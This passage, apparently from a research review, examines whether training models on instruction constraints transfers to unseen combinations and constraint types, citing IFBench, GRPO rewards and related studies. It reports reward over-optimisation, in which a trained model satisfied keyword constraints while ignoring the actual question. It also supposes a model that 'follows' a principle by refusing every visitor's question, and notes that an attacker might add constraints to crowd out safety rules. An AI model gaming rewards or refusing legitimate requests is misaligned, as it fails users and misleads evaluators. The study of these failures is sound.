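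Some of the difficulty also came from writing about the missing topic rather than understanding the command. In a further test, the language model used in classifier guidance was trained on reports about that topic, without commands, while the classifier still never saw them. Accuracy on the topic rose from 3.8% to 20.3%, or from 7.1% to 41.6% with the extra topics. Today's models start with this advantage because their pretraining data covers nearly every topic.

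### The choice of held-out combinations

Leaving out one topic's pairings at a time is an easy test. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* that the result depends heavily on how many combinations are missing, and which. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews labeled for two to four attributes, such as sentiment, topic and tense, which gives 8 to 40 combinations per collection. In the easiest protocol, training covers all combinations but one. In the second, it covers half, which an algorithm picks to make the pairs of attributes in training as different as possible from those in the test. In the hardest, it covers as few combinations as possible while still including every attribute.

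| Method | One combination held out (%) | Half held out (%) | Fewest in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL (control codes) | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

Each arrow points from the score on familiar combinations to the score on new ones. The scores are averages over the attributes, so a text with the right sentiment but the wrong tense still gets partial credit. The share of texts with every attribute right must therefore be lower.

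CTRL and Contrastive Prefix learn from texts that carry several labels at once, whereas Distribution-Lens learns each attribute from its own data and then looks for texts that satisfy all of them. Distribution-Lens lost about 30 points even in the easiest protocol. The gates in Gurgurov and colleagues' steering experiment also worked much better together when they had been trained together. Training features one at a time seems to be a poor way to get them to combine.

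Random splits can hide the problem because they usually leave combinations very similar to each test combination in the training data. The training data may lack "negative, sport, present tense", for instance, but include "negative, sport, past tense" and "negative, film, present tense". When Zhong and colleagues chose the held-out half at random on one collection, CTRL and a similar method lost almost no accuracy. The two methods lost about 6% and 2% of their accuracy when the team's algorithm chose the half.

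Zhong and colleagues suspect that models treat a new combination as if it were the nearest familiar one. A model that had seen positive texts about sport only in the past tense might answer a request for the present tense in the past tense anyway. Their remedy is a form of *meta-learning*, which makes the model practise recombination during training. At each step, a copy of the model takes a trial update on one batch of texts. The method then tests the copy on a second batch that recombines the attributes of the first, and updates the real model to reduce both losses:

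total loss = L(θ; batch) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; batch); recombined batch)

Here θ is the parameters that learn the controls, L is the training loss, α is the trial step size and λ is the weight on the recombined batch. The method raised accuracy on new combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but ten of the gains were under one point. The largest was 3.64 points, from 74.63% to 78.27%, for CTRL on Yelp reviews. That model scored 86.11% on familiar combinations, so most of the gap between familiar and new combinations remained. Covering more combinations in training appears to help more than the method does. CTRL scored 65.9% on new combinations when training included the fewest combinations, 70.0% when it included half, and 75.1% when it included all but one.

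Those methods mostly ran on small models. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Qwen3-8B and features that a program can check, such as language, length range and capitalisation. The researchers kept the model fixed and learned an input vector for each of 15 features. They then learned one more vector to serve as "and", using pairs of only 11 of those features. Responses satisfied both directives 90.9% of the time on trained pairs and 76.9% on pairs that included at least one of the other four features.

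The 14-point drop probably occurred because the new pairs were harder, not because they were new. Ordinary written directives involved no training in this experiment, yet their success rate fell even further on the same pairs, from 90.7% to 71.8%. German, for example, clashes with title case because it has its own capitalisation rules. Many hold-out studies lack this control, so some of the "generalisation gaps" they report may be differences in difficulty.

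The "and" vector, trained only on pairs, also worked on new sets of three, scoring 59.5% compared with 54.0% for written directives. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding sets of three to the training lowered the score on new sets of three from 68.0% to 63.9%. Radevski and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had already learned a general way of combining features from pairs.

### Skills that training never combined

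Topic, length and capitalisation are easy to recognise. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, studied features that take more understanding to produce. They asked models to write a short text on a given topic that demonstrated several language skills without naming them. The text had to have fewer sentences than skills, so five skills had to fit into at most four sentences. To earn full marks, it had to show every skill, stay on topic, make sense and keep to the length limit.

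The training data combined 53 literary and rhetorical skills from a set of 101. The other 48, which covered reasoning, logic, common sense, physical knowledge, pragmatics and understanding other people's minds, never appeared in combination. GPT-4 wrote the 13,957 training texts, each with one, two or three skills, and graded the results. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on the held-out skills, counting the best of three attempts.

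| Skills requested | Before training (%) | Trained on single skills (%) | Trained on one to three skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 87 | 96 |
| 2 | 28 | 43 | 78 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The middle column matters most. Training on single skills made the model much better at each one but hardly changed its ability to combine three. Only training on combinations improved that ability, even for skills that the training never combined. With three skills, the rate of full marks rose by 33 percentage points on the held-out skills and by 22 on the trained ones, a transfer ratio of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the held-out skills were easier to combine, so the exact ratio means little, but the transfer was clearly substantial. A second model, Mistral-7B, improved from 8% to 49% on three held-out skills and from 1% to 26% on four.

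The abstract calls the held-out skills "previously unseen", which is misleading. According to a footnote, they appeared in the single-skill texts so that the model would at least know them. The study therefore tests new combinations of known features, including larger combinations than any in training, but not features that were absent from training. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the trained and held-out skills are "near relatives".

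GPT-4, the original grader, might have favoured models trained on its own texts. Regrading some of the results with Claude 3 Opus produced higher scores overall but showed the same pattern. For combinations of three skills drawn from the whole list, the untrained model's score rose from 2% to 7% and the trained model's from 33% to 57%.

Reinforcement learning has produced mixed results on similar questions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers, including some whose solutions had structures absent from training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two kinds of mathematics problem separately and improved on each, but improved much less on problems that needed both skills. The difference may be that every number puzzle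 requires combining steps, whereas the separate mathematics problems gave no practice in combining the two skills. That would fit the single-skill column in the table above. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills did not transfer strongly to tasks that also needed an operation missing from training.

### Many directives at once

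A model can handle new combinations perfectly well and still fail most long lists of directives. If failures are independent, the chance of satisfying all of them is the product of the individual chances:

P(all k directives met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If the model follows each of six directives 95% of the time, it follows all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If it follows each one 90% of the time, it follows all six about 53% of the time. To follow all six 95% of the time, it would need to follow each one about 99.1% of the time.

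Vasileva's abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference reports almost exactly this behaviour in 14 models, tested on 30 types of constraint checked by a program. The average correlation between failures was 0.017, where 1 would mean that two constraints always failed together. The models stopped complying reliably when given more than five or six constraints. Compliance with relational constraints declined 2.4 times faster than compliance with lexical ones, which concern the choice of words and letters.

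A longer version from August 2026, with 36 constraint types and 15 models, reports a correlation of 0.067. Structural constraints such as word and sentence counts degrade fastest, at 2.0 times the lexical rate, while several relational ones degrade little. The finding that failures are nearly independent therefore looks robust, but the ranking of constraint types depends on which constraints and models the test includes.

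Vasileva also measured the number of constraints at which each model's success rate on the whole list fell below half. It was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Newer models can probably handle more. Part of the drop came from limits on output length. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five when it had more room for its output, and Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its output allowance quadrupled.

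The multiplication works only with one model's own success rates. The 15 models averaged 41% per item on lists of eight. Multiplying that average across all eight items would give 0.08% for the whole list, but the actual rate was 5.7%. The main reason is probably that the average mixes strong models, which often pass whole lists, with weak ones that almost never do.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a model seem to generalise less well when a test requires it to satisfy several constraints at once. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) trained an image generator on simple scenes and tested it on more complex ones. This closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on complex scenes when each count of objects was scored separately, but only 55% when every count in an image had to be right. The paper concludes that models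 learn to satisfy many constraints together from large scenes, but arithmetic alone could produce much of this difference. Suppose training on complex scenes would raise the success rate for each count from 50% to 90%, and training on simple scenes closes 79% of that gap, reaching 81.6%. With five independent counts, the chance of getting them all right is 3% for the untrained model, 36% after training on simple scenes and 59% after training on complex ones, so simple scenes close only 59% of the gap on whole images.

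Planning, revising and retrying do little to offset the multiplication. Asking models to plan before writing made no difference in Vasileva's tests. Asking them to check and revise their answers, or giving them five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Five attempts helped about two-fifths as much as five independent attempts would have, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. The only lasting improvement comes from getting models to follow each directive more reliably.

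Some failures do occur together. A model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number, and such constraints had correlations of around 0.5. Value principles may well overlap in the same way. If the hospital's model misses the risk that a visitor could infect patients, it will violate both "put outsiders first" and "avoid serious harm". The chance of obeying both would then be higher than the product of the separate chances, but the second principle would provide little protection when the model violated the first.

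Vasileva also gave models pairs of constraints that they could not satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". All 15 models prioritized the required word, although nobody had told them to. They included it 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. A model could likewise follow a formatting rule over the hospital's directive without being told to. Vasileva suggests that an attacker might add constraints to make a model neglect the ones about safety, but the study did not test this.

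A deployer can estimate how well a model will follow a list of instructions without testing every combination. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on up to ten compatible instructions at a time. A simple statistical model using only the number of instructions predicted success on unseen combinations with an error of about 10%. Trained on lists of up to nine, it predicted success on lists of ten with an average error of 0.03. This worked because the individual instructions were all fairly easy and didn't conflict. It is less likely to work when one directive changes how the model must carry out another. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether 36 models could write a sentence using given concepts in a set order,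 and even the best succeeded only about 75% of the time.

Harada and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed more answers than programs did. With five instructions, the programs passed 57.4% of answers as satisfying the whole list, while GPT-4o passed 81.5%. The gap widened with more instructions. This is a problem for repeating these tests with values, because a hospital that tested "put outsiders first" this way would have to rely on model judges, which may miss the failures that accumulate in long lists.

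### Combinations already in the pretraining data

Combination leakage could affect all these experiments, because a combination held out of the final stage of training may still have appeared earlier. Pretraining text contains plenty of short sports reports and formal German, so a model that writes either may be reproducing a combination from pretraining rather than combining the features.

Leakage has a measurable effect in models that match images with captions. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* used a common set of captioned images as a stand-in for such models' training data. In one popular benchmark, only 1.2% of the samples shared no object-attribute pairings with that set. The correct captions overlapped with it 79.8% of the time and the incorrect ones 41.8%, so a model could often choose correctly just by picking the more familiar caption. On artificial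 images, nine models' accuracy fell steadily as more of the pairings were new.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose dropping the split between training and test combinations. They show a model the whole dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces it. If the model can identify how the parts combine, it can write a short program with one rule per part; otherwise it must list the examples one by one.

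In their task, the input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four of the cells. There are 16 possible inputs, and the model sees them all. A program that captures the structure needs a table with 2 × (4 + 16) = 40 entries, and one that lists every example needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. The score runs from 100 for the shortest table to 0 for the longest:

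score = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

L is the number of entries in the program's table, plus 20 for every example the program gets wrong. In the formula, any L below 40 counts as 40, and any L above 320 counts as 320.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but only 0.7 when each letter controlled four random cells. The best of the 11 models on the random grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10.0. The programs o3-mini wrote for the random grids contained almost no errors, but they were nearly as long as a full list of the examples. It got the outputs right without finding the rule behind them, which an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

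The method has drawbacks as a test of control. It measures whether a model can discover a rule and express it in code, whereas a deployer wants to know whether the model will obey two directives together. Familiarity may still help the model, since grids that change row by row are more common than grids with scattered cells. Xu and colleagues say only that the method deals with leakage "to some extent". It also doesn't suit directives such as "put outsiders first" and "be brief", because no short program maps them to the right answer for a visitor with a cough.

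Another approach is to estimate how much leakage there could be. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that, with common skills removed, a random set of five skills and a topic has an 11% chance of appearing somewhere in two trillion tokens of text. A model that succeeds on more than 11% of such sets must be producing some combinations that it never read. After some four-skill texts were added to the training, Llama-2-13B-Chat reached 16% and Mistral-7B 23% on the skills they had been trained to combine. On the held-out skills, they reached only 5% and 2%, so by this estimate memory could explain those successes.

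For smaller sets of skills, the single-skill control provides better evidence. The Llama model trained on single skills combined three held-out skills 5% of the time, compared with 37% for the one trained on combinations. Both models had the same pretraining text, so leaked combinations can't explain the difference on their own, although they may have made combining easier to learn.

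## Experiments that hold out whole surface features

In the experiments on combinations, every feature appeared somewhere in training. A stricter test leaves some features out. A model might be trained on directives about length, keywords and bullet points, then tested on directives to end every sentence with an emoji or use only words with a prime number of letters. If the training helps with these new directives, the model has learned something more general than how to control the features it was trained on.

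Surface features suit this test because programs can score the results. Transfer to a new feature should also be easiest with them, since modern models already recognize something like an emoji, and it is clear whether a sentence ends with one. Poor transfer would therefore be a bad sign for value-relevant features, while good transfer would be only mildly encouraging.

### How a program's check becomes a reward

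IFEval, a 2023 test, attaches one to three of its 25 types of constraint to each request, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or an answer entirely in lowercase. As the test became popular, developers began to train for it, usually by generating practice examples. Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, describes combining generated requests with constraints from IFEval's own list. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Such a score can't show whether a model follows constraints in general or just these 25 types.

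Pyatkin and colleagues therefore wrote 58 new types of constraint for IFBench, a test with 300 prompts. One requires every sentence to have more alliterative words than the one before, and another requires quotation marks nested three levels deep. Some of the constraints came from people who had tried them on chatbots, and others cover basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting. The researchers added most of the constraints to real user requests that they had kept unpublished, and had people check that each constraint suited its request.

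For training, they wrote another 29 types, called IFTrain, to cover the building blocks of common constraints. These include repeating the user's request word for word, avoiding full stops and starting every sentence with a given word. Together with IFEval's 25 types, this made 54 types of training constraint.

The results of the programs' checks become the reward:

reward = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_n w_n

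Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, suppose a group had only four answers, which satisfied 3, 2, 2 and 1 of three equally weighted constraints. The answers satisfy two constraints on average, so training would make the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

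This explains two later results. If all 16 answers fail every constraint, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so the method depends on the model complying at least occasionally. The reward also ignores the quality of the answer, so a recipe and a page of nonsense score the same if they satisfy the same constraints.

### Gains on trained and unseen constraints

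The main experiment began with an 8-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 3, an open model that had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training. The table shows its overall scores and its scores on four categories from each test.

| Constraints | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval, types in training** | 81.1 | 92.2 | 11.1 | 59 |
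| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 9.1 | 53 |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 | 86 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 16.1 | 78 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 20.7 | 66 |
| **IFBench, new types** | 25.5 | 44.6 | 19.1 | 26 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 45 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 | 44 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 | 27 |

These overall scores gave the transfer ratio of 1.72 reported earlier, although training removed a much smaller share of the errors on IFBench. Both measures show transfer, but the share of errors removed better reflects what a deployer would experience, because the trained model still failed more than half of the unseen constraints.

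Transfer also varied greatly by category. Performance on word constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, improved by 41 points. Performance on counting constraints improved by only 8 points, although several training constraints also required counting. This may be because a model can learn to take a constraint more seriously without learning to count more accurately.

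The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, with a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. According to the tables, both starting scores belong to the finished TÜLU 3 model, which had a further round of training, and 45.9 is the score of a different trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using the introduction's figures hardly affects the conclusion, since they give a transfer ratio of 1.73 and error reductions of 56% and 24%.

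Of two other chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about equally on both tests (a ratio of 1.01), while OLMo 2 gained more than twice as much on IFBench as on the other test (2.18). Much of the variation in ratios came from the models' different starting scores. The three models began between 16.7% and 31.3% on IFBench and finished between 44.6% and 45.9%. This suggests that the training recipe mattered more than the starting model for how well they followed new constraints.

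Some of the new test constraints closely resemble training constraints, and one appears in both lists, although Pyatkin and colleagues state that the lists don't overlap. The shared constraint requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. The similar ones require ten palindromes instead of one, limit how often a word can repeat instead of banning repeated words, and require the text between two word positions instead of two character positions.

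About eight of the 58 test constraints are this similar to one in IFTrain. If each prompt had one constraint, all 58 came up equally often, and training took those eight from complete failure to complete success, they would account for about 14 of the 19 points gained. Even on this extreme assumption, some of the gain must have come from less familiar constraints, and their true share was probably much larger. But the test mixes new features with new versions of trained ones, and a single average doesn't show how much the model improved on each.

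### What the training needs to include

Pyatkin and colleagues then found that training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one. Using up to five or six worked better than using up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Part of the benefit could come from more practice per prompt, but He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in *From Complex to Simple*. They trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on small sets of instructions with either one constraint or several. On a test with one to five constraints, training on mostly single constraints lowered the model's score from 32.6% to 30.2%, while training on several raised it to 33.6%.

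Adding more types of constraint helped less evenly. In another set of runs, the model trained on the 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. Its IFEval score was highest with all 25, but its IFBench score depended less on the number of IFEval types. Training on more types therefore improved performance on those types much more than on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues still conclude that a larger and more varied set helps. Their experiment with number ranges, described earlier, also suggests that much of what the model learns is specific to what it trained on.

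The most direct test of new categories was to remove one whole category of IFEval constraints from training at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most. Removing letter-case or format constraints barely changed it, leaving it at about 89.7%.

These results show that length and keywords need training of their own, but they are weak evidence that a model can learn to control letter case and format from training on other features. The scores cover the whole test, not just the category left out of training, and some categories had much more room to improve. Before training, the model already followed format constraints 94.2% of the time, so leaving them out could make little difference, whereas it followed length constraints only 68.6% of the time.

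The training method mattered less for unseen constraints than for trained ones. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), an alternative to GRPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% and DPO 79.7% on IFEval, which tests the trained constraints. On IFBench, which tests unseen ones, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%.

This GRPO run also shows that the main result depends on the details of training. It began with the same TÜLU model as the main experiment but gained only about 5 points on IFBench and 8.5 on IFEval, a transfer ratio of 0.6 instead of 1.72. It used about 32,000 prompts, while most of the team's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000. A well-tuned recipe can therefore achieve the larger ratio, but other developers shouldn't expect it every time they train on constraints.

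Reasoning before answering appears to help with new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models directly, using a format in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the TÜLU model built on the same base, although it scored four points lower on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B also scored about eight points higher on IFBench than its chat version. These runs allowed much longer outputs and changed other settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. But it makes sense that planning would help most when a constraint is unfamiliar.

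Models also did much better on unseen constraints when they only had to rewrite an answer already in the conversation. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied the constraints 71.7% of the time in that setting, compared with 45.9% when it had to answer a request and obey the constraint together. Many of its failures probably came from the difficulty of doing both at once, not from misunderstanding the constraint.

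### When the constraint crowds out the task

Training on constraints made the TÜLU model's answers worse. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and when GPT-4.1 compared answers from before and after training, ignoring the constraints, it preferred the earlier ones. The model hadn't lost much ability, since its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by only one or two points.

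In one example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, four keywords and the word "interview" five times. The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and never mentioned the flowers. This is *over-optimisation*, in which training increases a measurable reward but undermines what the reward was meant to encourage.

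The flower shop answer is easy to recognise as a failure, but a similar failure on a directive about values could be much harder to spot. If the hospital's model learned to follow "put the interests of people outside the conversation first" by refusing every visitor's question, a judge checking only that directive might give it the top score.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a second score from a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the score from the programs and S the score from the reward model, the final reward F is

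- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

An answer that satisfies a constraint therefore earns a bonus if it is good and a penalty if it is poor. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, close to its starting value. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the model scored only 30% on IFBench, so it kept less than a quarter of the original gain on unseen constraints, compared with almost half on IFEval.

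The difference may partly reflect shorter training, since this run stopped after 1,100 steps and a typical run lasted 2,000. It could also mean that much of the transfer came from a general habit of prioritizing the constraint. That habit would extend to new directives, as a deployer wants, but a model that applies it regardless of the task isn't following instructions in a useful way.

The loss of quality isn't inevitable. *VerIF* used a reward that combined programs with a judge model, which checked constraints on style and content. One trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and another's fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The first had a lot of room to improve because it had not yet had preference training. Even so, a reward that covers more of what makes an answer good leaves a model fewer ways to satisfy the constraints with a useless answer.

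### Why other studies found less transfer, or more

Several other studies trained models on some constraints and tested them on others, and their results varied widely. The table includes those that report scores on both. The ratios are only roughly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring.

| Study | Gain on trained constraints | Gain on the other test | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
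| Pyatkin and colleagues, TÜLU 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 1.72 |
| He and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 29.9 → 48.2 | 42.0 → 42.8 | 0.04 |
| Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 → 88.1 | 70.8 → 79.1 | 0.16 |
| Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, SALMONN | 7.50 → 8.62 (of 10) | 7.24 → 7.43 (of 10) | 0.18 |

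He and colleagues found the least generalization to held-out constraints. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on 1,467 instructions, most of which had three to five of IFEval's constraints. They then tested it on FollowBench, whose constraints are almost entirely different and include style and the details of a described situation. Its total score barely changed, and they concluded that models trained on certain constraints "can hardly generalize to unseen constraints directly".

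The total combines two opposite results, however. On instructions with only one category of constraint, scores mostly stayed flat or fell. Style, for example, dropped from 84.0% to 77.3%. On instructions that mixed categories, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. There were only 85 mixed instructions, so successes rose from 22 to 31, but a second version of the trained model reached 33. The model had practised satisfying several demands together, and this seems to be the skill that transferred. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that practising combinations of literary skills helped with skills that training had never combined.

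Ye and colleagues also found modest transfer, but for a different reason. They trained six models on 7,906 instructions with constraints on content, format, language and length that a program could check. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 52 points on their own test and by 8 on IFEval. IFEval covers many of the same kinds of constraint, such as keywords, word counts and letter case, so its features were hardly new to the model. Most of the extra gain on their test must have come from learning its wording and formats. The stronger models also had little room to improve on IFEval. Qwen3-14B, in its reasoning mode, scored 86.88% there both before and after training, while gaining 21 points on their test.

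They also examined the models' internals to find the source of the improvement. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The changes were spread fairly evenly across layers. In their examples, words that expressed a constraint, such as "5 words" or "capitalized", influenced the output more after training, and irrelevant words influenced it less.

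If training mainly makes a model pay more attention to constraints, it should help with any constraint the model already understands. That could plausibly explain a general habit of following directives. But the evidence is weak, because the parameters that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, and a few examples aren't enough to tell how often the pattern occurs. A better test would copy only the attention changes into the original model and measure how much of the improvement remained, on both familiar and unfamiliar constraints. The small gains on IFEval also suggest that following directives depends on much more than attention to constraints.

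Transfer can also be weak in the other direction, from content to form. Chandra and colleagues trained SALMONN, a model that takes speech as input and describes how the person speaks, on instructions to describe six aspects of speech, such as emotion, the speaker's usual manner or the impression made on a listener. A judge model scored how well its descriptions followed these instructions, and the average rose from 7.50 to 8.62 out of 10.

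The researchers then gave the model 36 instructions that differed from the training ones in wording and in the kind of output required. These asked for outputs such as structured data, lists of tags, very short answers, numerical ratings and answers from the viewpoint of a call-centre evaluator.

| Form of instruction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative description | 6.30 | 6.69 |
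| Named fields and values | 7.86 | 7.85 |
| Tags or lists | 7.45 | 8.28 |
| Minimal command | 6.90 | 6.67 |
| Given persona | 7.67 | 7.68 |

Only tags and lists improved substantially. The unweighted average of the five rose by 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 on the trained instructions. A version trained on captions from an earlier dataset, without the six kinds of instruction, scored 5.35 on minimal commands, below the untrained model's 6.90. Variety in training seems to have prevented some damage without providing much new control. All of this training used example answers, so the model never got a reward for obeying an unfamiliar instruction in its own way.

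*VerIF* found broader gains after training two models on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The constraints covered length, keywords, format, content and style. Scores rose in most of IFEval's categories, including letter case, punctuation and combined responses, which were not among the five trained types. The exceptions were constraints on how an answer starts or ends, and language, where the score was already 100%. The gains were larger on the trained types. One model's score for following system prompts also rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, although its training data contained only single user requests.

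Variety in the training instructions is the most likely reason for these differences. Pyatkin and colleagues used 54 types of constraint, and *VerIF* used constraints that a language model wrote to fit thousands of different answers. Chandra and colleagues used only six kinds of instruction, and He and colleagues used 25 types and fewer than 1,500 instructions. The distance between the training and test instructions matters too, since IFBench mostly tests more counting, copying and formatting, while FollowBench tests whether a model can adopt a style or respond to a situation. The training method probably matters less, since GRPO and DPO gave similar results on IFBench. No study has changed variety and distance separately while holding everything else fixed, so their relative importance is uncertain.

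*VerIF* repeated its training with rewards for only some of the constraints, which bears directly on whether control over form carries over to features that need judgment. IFEval and its multi-turn, multilingual version, Multi-IF, use constraints checked by a program. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Constraints rewarded in training | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF, third turn (%) | CFBench (%) |
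|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Only those a program checks | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Only those a judge model checks | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Both | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

Rewarding only program-checked constraints raised scores on both program-checked tests but lowered the score on the broader one. Rewarding only judged constraints raised all three scores, and it helped more with program-checked constraints than rewarding those constraints directly. In this experiment, training on features that need judgment improved control over features of form, but not the other way around.

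The comparison wasn't quite fair, because about 78% of the training constraints needed a judge, so the program-only version had much less to learn from. If its training prompts still contained the other constraints, it may also have learned that it could ignore them. And constraints on style and content require judgment but don't necessarily raise questions of harm or fairness. Still, this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether training on word counts alone would give a developer control over harder features, and here it didn't.

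### What a high IFBench score means now

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, scored below 50% on IFBench. *All evaluations*, a list of the tests used by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, describes IFBench's constraints as "out-of-domain", meaning different from those in training. That may no longer be true for models trained since the test came out.

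A newer model's high score on IFBench could reflect a more general ability to follow directives. Models have become much better at reasoning, which seemed to help even small models with unfamiliar constraints. The score could also reflect practice on IFBench's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues published the constraints and the programs that check them, along with IFTrain and their training prompts, so a developer can generate thousands of new requests with the same constraints without copying any test prompts. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the TÜLU model on IFEval's types, it reached 92.2% on IFEval. Practice on IFBench's types could likewise produce a high score on IFBench, and its constraints would no longer be held out for models trained that way.

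The low scores of 2025 were also ambiguous, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. They took the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as evidence that most models had overfitted to IFEval, but it could also reflect difficulty, since writing ten palindromes is harder than writing 400 words regardless of practice. Their training runs are better evidence of narrow learning, because adding IFEval constraint types to the training helped with IFEval more than with new constraints.

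To separate general skill from practice, researchers would need to write new constraints after a model's release and match them in difficulty to the familiar ones. If the model did equally well on both, the ability would be general, at least for surface features. A large drop would mean that developers had trained models on IFBench's constraint types, as they did with IFEval's. A developer with access to the training data could run a cleaner test by training two copies of a model, one with IFBench's constraint types and one without, and comparing their scores on a third set of constraints.

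## Experiments that hold out safety rules and value principles

A model that can end every sentence with an emoji on request may still fail to follow a new *principle*, a short statement of how it should behave, such as the hospital's instruction to put outsiders first. To test whether training on some principles helps a model follow others, researchers have to train on values directly and hold some of them out. Three studies from 2024 and 2026 did this, and all found large gains on rules or principles that were new to the model. But a polite, thorough answer satisfies many principles even if the model was never given them, so a high score on new principles doesn't always mean that they steered the model.

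### Values mixed with style

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) suspected that open models handle unfamiliar system prompts badly because developers usually train them with a single generic one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They had GPT-4 Turbo write three system prompts for each of about 66,000 user requests, about 197,000 in total. Every system prompt combined four preferences, one each for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For example, one system prompt for a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python asked for code straight away, written for someone who knows the basics, with several solutions and attention to the ethics of coding. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote an answer to suit each system prompt. The team trained Mistral 7B v0.2 to reproduce these answers and called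 the result Janus.

Janus was tested on 921 new system prompts, which GPT-4 Turbo had written for 315 other requests. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of the standard chat version of Mistral 75.2% of the time, those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 72.4% of the time, and those of GPT-4 66.4% of the time. All these models are now well out of date.

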